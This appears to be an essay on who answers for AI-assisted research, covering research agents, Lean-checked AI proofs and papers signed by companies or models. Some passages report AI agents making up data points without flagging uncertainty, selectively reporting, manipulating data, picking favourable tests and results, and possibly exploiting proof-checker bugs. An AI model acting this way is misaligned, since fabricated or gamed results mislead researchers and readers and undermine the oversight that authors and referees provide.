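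Other decisions need knowledge of the particular data. *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a study that scans the genome for variants linked to a disease. AI can write the code that filters out poor-quality data. But the article argues that AI can't decide how strict the filter should be for the study's participants and equipment, or recognise that a cluster of apparent discoveries may be a single signal, repeated because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. An author without this expertise needs a co-author who has it.

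When an AI tool copies data from published papers, an author has to check every value against the source. In the tritium project, an agent had to read data points off a graph. It ignored some points, made up others and did not flag any uncertainty, and in the end the researchers read the points by hand. In a case study of reviews in health economics, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), AI extraction was about 73% accurate on average, and the data extracted from every study contained at least one error.

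Checking an AI-generated image of a cell cannot make it a record of a real cell. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, told the panel that she opposed using AI to generate or enhance images of human specimens, cells, tissues and organisms. For graphs, Auslander recommends plotting the data with a script that others can rerun, and would prohibit asking a chatbot to smooth a curve to make a trend look more convincing. An LLM may help debug the script.

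Researchers can openly use synthetic data, which software generates to stand in for real observations. Hswen wants authors to disclose these data, compare them with relevant real data and show that they suit the purpose.

### Supervising research agents

AI research agents carry out many of these tasks in sequence, so the author sees less of each one. A review of these agents by Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini opens with a hypothetical scientist in the near future, whose agent spends two weeks running experiments, analysing the data and drafting a paper. The scientist reads the draft, likes it, makes some revisions and approves it for submission.

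Authors must do more than read the draft. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, found that autonomous research systems can introduce flaws that the finished manuscript does not show, such as selective reporting and undisclosed manipulation of data. Access to the full record of the work made these flaws much easier to detect. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) lists four problems that the same researchers had earlier found in two such systems. A paper can have any of these problems and still look rigorous. The systems chose favourable datasets for their tests, let test data overlap with training data, misused measures of performance, and selected results after seeing them.

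Pennock and colleagues give scientists three duties, the first of which is to oversee the agent. Scientists should treat it like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expect mistakes, and stay involved at the important decision points instead of waiting for the draft. This is good advice about how much attention to pay, but supervisors also need the code, data and logs, because an agent's explanation of a strange result is itself AI output that they have to check.

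The authors' second duty is to disclose exactly what the agent did, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them, and to give its name, version and training data. Users of commercial models often cannot describe the training data, because the developers keep it private.

The third is accountability after publication. Authors must answer questions, share data and code, correct the paper if necessary and respond to allegations of misconduct. Pennock and colleagues accept that this may seem harsh, since the head of a laboratory is not usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They reply that if an agent's users do not take responsibility for what it does, nobody will. This argument justifies making users answer questions, but not blaming those who supervised the agent carefully. Pennock and colleagues themselves ask for clearer guidance on the difference between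 reckless and negligent use.

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, suggest that teams appoint an AI guarantor, a contributor who takes responsibility for the integrity of all AI-assisted content. They worry about a responsibility gap, in which the agent can't be accountable and the people around it lack the training, or even the ability, to verify what it did. An AI guarantor could keep the logs, know the tools' typical failures and make sure nobody assumes a colleague has checked the work.

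Like other guarantors, a guarantor for AI-generated content may not have all the necessary expertise. A specialist in AI may notice that an agent tested a program badly but not that its quality threshold is wrong for a particular group of patients. The role would work best if the guarantor found a suitable person to check each part. Under a rule like arXiv's, the other authors would still be responsible. Future guarantors will also need to have learned to do the work themselves. Hosseini and colleagues point out that today's senior researchers learned the basics by doing the tasks manually, and that people who lose those skills to automation won't be able to verify its results.

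### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Hosseini and colleagues concede that finding and fixing an AI agent's errors may sometimes take more effort than working without it. Pennock and colleagues argue that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability. That is a reason to check even when checking wastes time, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) measured the time needed for data extraction, the job of copying details from published studies into a review. People took 36 minutes on average. ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its work. The review reduced ChatGPT's speed advantage from about 80 times as fast as a person to less than three times as fast.

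Other studies found smaller gains. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), a randomised trial, found that AI assistance cut the time by about 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025) describes a pilot with two medical researchers, in which experts with AI took 83.3 seconds per task, including time spent verifying its output, compared with 113.9 seconds for experts alone. Accuracy was 0.85 with AI and 0.80 without it, so some errors remained even after verification.

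Data extraction suits AI because the source is at hand, and participants in the pilot said the tool helped them find the relevant passage quickly. Checking takes much longer when the author has to redo the work, as with the tritium graph, or read a literature for the first time to judge a generated synthesis of it. The objection is often right for such tasks, and an author who saves time on them has probably skipped reading that the paper needed anyway.

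Using an LLM to save effort is safest when the author already knows what the output should look like. Auslander gives the example of a researcher who has decided how to plot some data but can't remember the command in a particular programming language. An LLM supplies the command, and the researcher can see almost at once whether it does what they intended.

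## Can authors answer for AI-generated results they do not fully understand?

Checking an AI-generated result usually means working through it until it makes sense. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person has followed. A mathematician who publishes such a proof may be almost certain that the theorem is true but unable to explain why. In that case, the mathematician lacks what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

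### The Leiden Declaration and its successors

In autumn 2025 about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. Many worried about the growing number of proofs written partly or wholly by AI. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that journal editors were receiving more of these proofs than they could vet. Participants decided to write a joint statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had 2,616 signatories that month.

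The signatories begin with the values they want to preserve. Specific authors should take credit for results and "assume responsibility for their correctness". A proof should make its conclusion certain and show why it is true. Mathematical arguments should be open to independent checking and understandable without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Under the Declaration, responsibility for work involving AI "remains exclusively with the human authors". Its main recommendations, according to Sloman, include disclosing the use of AI in research and ensuring that all papers are peer reviewed.

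The value about responsibility covers only correctness, while understanding is part of a different value. Someone who signs a computer-checked proof without following it could therefore meet the first value but neglect the second. Another weakness is that the Declaration binds nobody, including the AI companies, some of which now put their own name or a model's in the byline. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, told Sloman that such companies often keep key details of their work private. Without those details, outsiders can check a finished proof but not how the company arrived at it.

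In *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper updated in September 2026, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom propose nine principles. In one, they observe that AI can let people publish correct results without understanding them, and conclude that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship or to show that someone is a competent mathematician. Under their principles, researchers may delegate a great deal to AI, but not critical judgement or responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. Researchers must also present AI-assisted results intelligibly, and may not leave all the work of presenting and checking them to other mathematicians.

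Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at minimum explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, they should explain it better. By this standard, a correct proof is unfinished if nobody can follow it. Huiberts thinks an expert who gets a result by prompting an AI model has the same duty to explain it.

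### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which are precise enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something already proved. Unlike human referees, it doesn't skip steps that look routine. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have vetted.

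Lean's kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one the author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It's easy to leave out "positive" when writing this in Lean. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

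A mistake that makes the formal statement false would be noticed, because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mistake in the formal version limited it to even numbers that are also odd, the proof checker Lean would accept a very short proof, since there are no such numbers. Someone who knows the mathematics has to read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in the paper.

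This can take a few minutes or many weeks. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

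An author also has to check that the formal theorem is the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" may easily assume that the code verifies the main result.

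Even when a Lean proof and a written proof establish the same theorem, their arguments may differ. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An author in this position can be confident in the theorem, but the computer has not checked the written argument.

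The remaining checks are mostly technical. Someone has to compile the code in Lean to see whether it works at all. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another program can then confirm that the code proves exactly the stated theorem and has not changed a definition on which the theorem depends.

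The kernel itself could also have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people began to fear that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. People usually guard against such bugs by running a proof through several checkers written by different people, since these are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

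None of these checks shows where the ideas came from. Lean will accept a formal proof that uses a trick from someone's 1987 thesis without citing it. Authors still have to search the literature, cite what they used, and, if they can, explain why the theorem is true.

### Two proofs from November 2026

On 23 November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) settled a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to join a group of towns by cable. The algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices.

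In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes three authors' account of what they and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each contributed to their work. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work.

Checking an argument and rewriting it more simply is a modest claim to credit but a strong basis for responsibility, because people who have done so can usually explain any step to a colleague. They would pass Mirończuk's test but might fail one like Auslander's for generated code, since they may not have been able to devise the algorithm themselves. That rule seems too strict for a published proof, because it would stop experts from vouching for an argument they understand completely but wouldn't have thought of.

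Some authors combine human and computer checks. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, acknowledges help from several AI models with proofs, drafting and exposition. Its authors also released Lean files, which a computer can check, for their shortest-path results.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, with no paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) puts the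 number of files in the archive at 175,187.

According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

Even so, it took only a day to establish that the proof was correct. Volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Rubinstein repeated the work on computers at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

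The comparison with Mathlib was especially convincing because the statement was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it 16 months earlier, and experts had since vetted it. Nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The classification of finite simple groups lacks this advantage because its definitions are in an AI-generated library.

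Alpöge understands part of the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account. He started the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He can therefore answer questions about the strategy, though he can hardly have followed every step.

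In a blog post on the day of the proof's release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A result about the Euler equations for fluids ranked first because it had both a human-readable proof and a formal one. A result about the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second because its paper was readable but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof ranked last, although Tao noted that there was at least a human author to talk to.

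In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released an earlier result about fluids, after spending weeks reworking arguments that contained a lot of AI input. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao (2026) found "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. A phone call like this is a good test of whether an author can answer for a result, because an author who has only run a checker would have little to say.

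Other people have done much of the work of explaining the Riemann proof. Rubinstein used three AI tools to help write a working guide, which was 265 pages long by 22 November. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the formal proof that passed the same kinds of checks in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. A shorter proof is easier to study, but an AI system can help shorten one without any person understanding it.

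Alfes and colleagues object to authors who leave presentation and checking entirely to others. The Riemann proof seems open to this criticism, since outsiders spent days verifying it and may spend years explaining it. Alpöge could reply that he supplied everything needed for a conclusive check and that a readable paper might have taken years to write. For a result this important, most mathematicians would probably rather have the proof now. They would have much less reason to be patient with a minor theorem presented the same way.

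### Is reliable verification enough?

One argument for accepting verification alone is that understanding a proof does not guarantee that it is correct. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and another mathematician had been reading them for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Masullo presumably understood his argument far better than anyone understood the 17 million lines of Lean, but readers had more reason to trust the Lean proof.

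The Fields Medallist Peter Scholze once had "small lingering doubts" about a proof of his own. According to slides published by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin formalised it with only minor corrections. The team verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. Scholze understood the argument but wasn't certain that it was right, and the team's check gave him the certainty he lacked. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts his wish to convince himself with an earlier project by Thomas Hales, who wanted a formal proof to convince the world.

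Mathematicians also use many theorems whose proofs they have never read. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can check every result. A proof assistant's kernel checks proofs much more thoroughly than a referee does, so relying on one seems at least as reasonable as citing a theorem that a referee has approved. But someone who cites a theorem relies on its authors to answer for it, and if those authors don't understand it either, readers have nobody to ask about it.

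The case for requiring authors to understand a proof depends on what the proof is for. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI has nearly "solved" mathematics, as many people have said of chess and Go. Verification would be enough if mathematicians only wanted to know which statements are true, but they often choose problems for the ideas they expect to find while solving them. Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example, a few days before OpenAI announced its solution. The answer would hardly change how anyone forecasts the weather, so its value lies mostly in what mathematicians learn by finding it. Tao worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

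This is a strong reason to want explanations, but a weaker reason to deny that authors can be responsible for results they can't explain, because what responsibility requires depends on what they claim. An author who claims that a theorem is true needs to understand the statement and have a reliable check that it's true. An author who claims that a particular argument is the reason it's true has to understand the argument. An author who claims that an idea is new has to know the earlier literature, and neither a formal proof nor understanding the argument provides that knowledge.

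Authors who don't fully understand a result can answer for it if they claim less. They can announce that the theorem has a formal proof, describe the checks and admit that they can't yet explain it. Alpöge came close to this with a short note and an archive. A signed 250,000-page AI-written exposition would have looked more like a normal paper, but it would have been worse, because readers would have taken the signature to mean that someone vouched for the explanation.

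Formal checking may also change what counts as reasonable care. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. If this becomes cheap and routine, an author who publishes a long AI-generated proof without a formal check will find it hard to argue that they took enough care. This does not justify demanding a formal version of everything at once. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage.

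### Fields without a proof checker

Experimental scientists have nothing like Lean's kernel, which can check a finished proof because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they found it. Two tables of blood pressures can be identical even if nurses took the readings in one and an LLM made up the other. A program can't distinguish them from the tables alone, so someone has to know how the numbers were produced.

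Scientists sign results they don't fully understand when they rely on colleagues. ICMJE's clinician may trust the biostatistician's analysis without being able to repeat it. This is reasonable because the biostatistician understands the analysis, has a reputation to protect and can answer questions about it. No single author understands the whole paper, but each part has an author who understands it. If an AI agent does the statistics and nobody on the team can explain them, the clinician has no such colleague to rely on. Trust in a colleague can also fail, as it did when Schön, who could have explained everything, lied to his 20 co-authors.

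Relying on an instrument is a closer comparison. Few biologists could build a DNA sequencer, but they can answer for its readings because engineers understand the machine, its error rate is known, and anyone can test it on a sample whose sequence is already established. Authors can test some AI tools in a similar way. Suppose a team uses an AI model to sort images of cells into healthy and diseased. Specialists label 300 images, and the model agrees with all of them. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be:

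0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The team can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. In a study of 10,000 cells, there could still be almost 100 mistakes, and the team won't know which cells they affect. The result also holds only for similar images. A new microscope, a different stain or an update to the model could change the error rate, so the team would have to test the model again. Lean's kernel checks the specific proof that an author publishes, whereas this kind of test shows only how often a tool is right.

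Calibration doesn't help with a conclusion that an AI model reaches only once. If an LLM suggests why a drug failed in older patients, there is no set of 300 similar questions with known answers to check the model against. An author has to either understand the reasoning well enough to judge it or test the explanation in a new study. Until then, the paper should present the explanation as a hypothesis.

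The origin of an idea matters much less when scientists can test it directly. A chemist may not know why an AI model picked one molecule out of millions as a possible antibiotic, but can make the molecule, add it to some dishes of bacteria and not others, and count the survivors. If the bacteria die only where the molecule is present, and other chemists get the same result, the chemist can answer for the claim that it kills them. That requires understanding the experiment, including why the untreated dishes are there, but not how the model chose the molecule. If the model also produces an explanation of how the molecule works, the chemist can't yet answer for that, because the experiment doesn't show how the molecule kills the bacteria.

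## Who answers when a company or an AI model signs the paper?

A chemist who tests a molecule that an AI model picked still signs the paper. Some AI companies now publish papers with no person in the byline. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans.

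### Corporate and model bylines

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator transforms vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all its vectors within it. For example, rotating a ball leaves its axis in place, so the axis is invariant. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

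A specialist can read five pages line by line, so the researchers who confirmed the argument can probably answer questions about it. But the byline doesn't name them. Almost nobody could follow the Riemann proof that Anthropic released two weeks earlier, but readers knew they could ask Levent Alpöge about it.

There is a good argument for naming Claude, because if the model found the proof, a researcher who signed alone would take credit for someone else's idea, much like a gift author. Readers learn less from a company's name about who or what had the idea, but they know which organization can withdraw the paper, pay for repairs or be sued. Claude can't do any of these things, so Anthropic has to do them for it.

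*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the statement that accompanied OpenAI's largest release, says the company publishes the results because it wants to advance human knowledge and because testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists. The statement is itself signed "OpenAI" and does not explain why the company signs instead of the employees who ran the model.

Both companies also control where their papers appear. In November, within hours of each other, they announced proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to the two papers, each in its company's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A reader who finds a mistake in either paper has no editor to write to and must rely on the company to correct it.

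### The 722 manuscripts

People were more involved in OpenAI's earlier release of results on ten problems, in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments, and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model later wrote a formal proof of each argument in Lean. Finding all the solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000.

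On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that reported solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model that generated the manuscripts, so outsiders could not run it to see how it arrived at a result.

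TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results corresponds to one problem, about one problem in eleven led to results that OpenAI published. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

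Checking such a release takes people far longer. A specialist who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 15 years. Computers could do part of the checking, but only 290 of the papers, about 40%, came with Lean code and, by Kevin Buzzard's count, only about a third had a formal proof of their main result.

OpenAI warned in the introductory file of its manuscript repository that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The warning is honest and limits what the company claims. But an author normally tries to find errors before publishing, and a general warning covering hundreds of papers leaves much of that work to readers.

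The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. According to its announcement, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The three are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but a count made after one day is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

In this case OpenAI was answerable, and it corrected the record quickly. Most of the biomedical papers that Maxim Topaz's team flagged for invented references still had no correction when the team reported on them. It also helped that OpenAI had signed all three papers. If three separate groups had written them, the two groups with dependent papers would have had to hear about the error and then decide what to do.

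OpenAI could not answer for the papers in all the ways that authors usually do. A mathematician who doesn't follow a step in a colleague's proof can call the colleague, as Terence Tao did with Tristan Buckmaster, but OpenAI's byline names no one to call. Withdrawing a paper also does the company little harm, whereas a retraction can damage a young researcher's career. And because OpenAI announced the withdrawals in its own repository, readers depended on it to admit the error and keep a record of it. A journal's editor, by contrast, can publish a retraction even if the authors object.

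Huiberts compares the release with what mathematicians expect of each other. When an author explains a result badly, a journal asks for revisions or a conference rejects the paper. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of leaving out proper attribution and spreading 372 results over 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals. OpenAI published the papers itself, so no editor could make it revise them first.

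Other mathematicians have begun to do some of this work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI's papers can be difficult to understand and have incomplete citations. They invite everyone from students to professors to help improve the papers, and are recruiting reviewers for particular fields. In November another group set up MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. These volunteers can make the papers much more useful, but they are doing work that an author owes readers, and they aren't named as authors.

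### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

A company that publishes a formal proof still has a duty to cite earlier work. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

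Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

This failure can hurt mathematicians who spent years on the groundwork for a famous theorem and may need the credit to get a job or a grant. The company needs academic credit less, so it has less to lose by sharing it and less excuse for leaving it out. The committee did the work of a referee for one very prominent result, but nobody could convene five experts for each of the 372 groups in the earlier release.

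### What mathematicians asked the companies to do

A week before OpenAI's October release, mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had published recommendations for this situation. The group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, announced its creation on 21 September 2026. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve, and more than 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can fall short of a majority, and people who answer such a survey may care more about the subject than most mathematicians.

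AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Its other recommendations are for companies that do so anyway, and they depend on whether anyone understands the result.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal, and giving talks where colleagues can ask questions. Claude's five-page paper may well fall into this category if one of the researchers who confirmed the argument fully understands it. That researcher should then present the paper and answer questions about it.

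Under AGMAI's recommendations, if nobody understands the result yet, the company should release it promptly but must also take responsibility for "ensuring that human understanding will follow". This is a new kind of duty, since an ordinary author has to understand the argument before signing. The company must help others understand the result, including by funding that work, but should not direct it. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide which efforts get the money, and the amount to depend on how important and complex the results are.

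OpenAI wrote that it had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations. It followed some of them much more closely than others:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI called it important to continue |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently | Nellore and colleagues found that citations could be incomplete; OpenAI promised to improve them in future releases |
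| Rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction | Nellore and colleagues found that the papers could be difficult to understand |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own, with rules for revisions and citations, and was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
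| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly which have been formalised | OpenAI supplied Lean code for many papers and promised more |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI published statistics on attempted problems |
| Fund human understanding, with nonprofits choosing the projects | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

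The first three rows are the most serious. AGMAI accepts that an LLM may not be able to match a good mathematician's citations or explanations, but says this doesn't excuse a company from doing its best. Prompting a model to search for earlier ideas and rewrite a proof takes little time compared with what hundreds of readers would need to do the same.

Funding is now closer to what AGMAI wanted. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that the Simons Foundation, a nonprofit, launched a $15 million programme in October to help mathematicians deal with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute cash, tools and computing, while the foundation runs the open call for proposals. Torres also points out a conflict, since the companies help pay for the community standards meant to govern their tools.

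Some mathematicians thought the release should not have happened. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request, to stop such tests, while claiming legitimacy from AGMAI. That criticism is fair, but AGMAI also wanted companies to release results as soon as possible once they existed, so withholding them would not have followed its advice either. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

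András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, disagrees with the request to keep AI away from certain problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he compares it to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value the experience of running experiments. A readable, checkable proof gives everyone new techniques to study, whoever or whatever found it. This is a good reason for a company to publish, but it doesn't reduce the company's duty to cite its sources. Juhász does not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution, though he notes that human mathematicians have often behaved badly towards each other too.

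### Why an AI model can't be accountable

Journals that bar AI authors rely mostly on the argument that an author must be able to take responsibility for a paper and an AI model cannot. Pennock and colleagues apply the same argument to AI research agents, however much of the research the agents do. They also object to calling the agents "scientists".

In American Scientist, Pennock explains that signing a scientific paper means authorising it as a fair report of the evidence, more than claiming to have written it. A novelist's claim to a book comes from having written it, but a scientist can sign a paper that a medical writer drafted because the scientist is vouching for the findings.

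The strength of the argument depends on which part of responsibility an AI model is supposed to lack. A model can do many of the checks that an author owes readers before publication. For example, several people used AI models to find problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof within hours. A model can also answer a question about a proof, possibly more clearly than a tired author would. But somebody has to check the answer, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The model also can't withdraw its own paper unless people have given it that power.

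The argument is most convincing for sanctions. When an author fakes data, a university can dismiss them and other scientists can stop trusting their work. An AI model has no job or career to lose. But Pennock, in American Scientist, doesn't rule out a future AI system that could bear responsibility and would therefore deserve to be a co-author.

None of this excludes companies. A company can correct a paper, pay compensation and lose customers, and it may still exist to deal with an error after the researchers have left. But it needs people to explain a proof, and it chooses which of them, if any, will talk to outsiders. Richard Smith's comparison of a guarantor to a government minister is useful here because the public knows the minister's name. A company could keep its name in the byline and also name an employee who will answer questions.

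### Do human authors meet the same standard?

Levy objects that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. A large medical study may need doctors at a dozen hospitals, a laboratory and a team of statisticians. A doctor may be indispensable at one hospital but unable to judge the statistics, and the statisticians can't verify how each hospital collected its data. Perhaps nobody understands both the overall result and how every part supports it. Some sciences also depend on computer models that many people have altered over the years, in ways nobody can reconstruct.

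Levy argues that ICMJE's accountability condition is either too strict or too loose. If authors must be able to vouch personally for the accuracy of the whole paper, the condition excludes a great many people whom medical journals now list as authors. If they need only be able to arrange for someone to investigate a problem, a research coordinator who contributed nothing to the science could meet it.

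Levy argues that this leaves three options. Journals could drop accountability and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. They could apply the strict standard and create a lesser category, "authorship-lite", for everyone else. Many important papers would then have no authors. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

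The second half of Levy's dilemma is weaker than the first. ICMJE requires authors to meet all four of its conditions, so a coordinator who can arrange an investigation but did none of the research is still not an author. The accountability condition is useful even if it doesn't identify authors by itself, because it obliges people who already know the project to find out what went wrong. They can do this without understanding every part. A hospital doctor can ask the statisticians to explain a strange result, while an AI model has no comparable standing to demand a laboratory's records.

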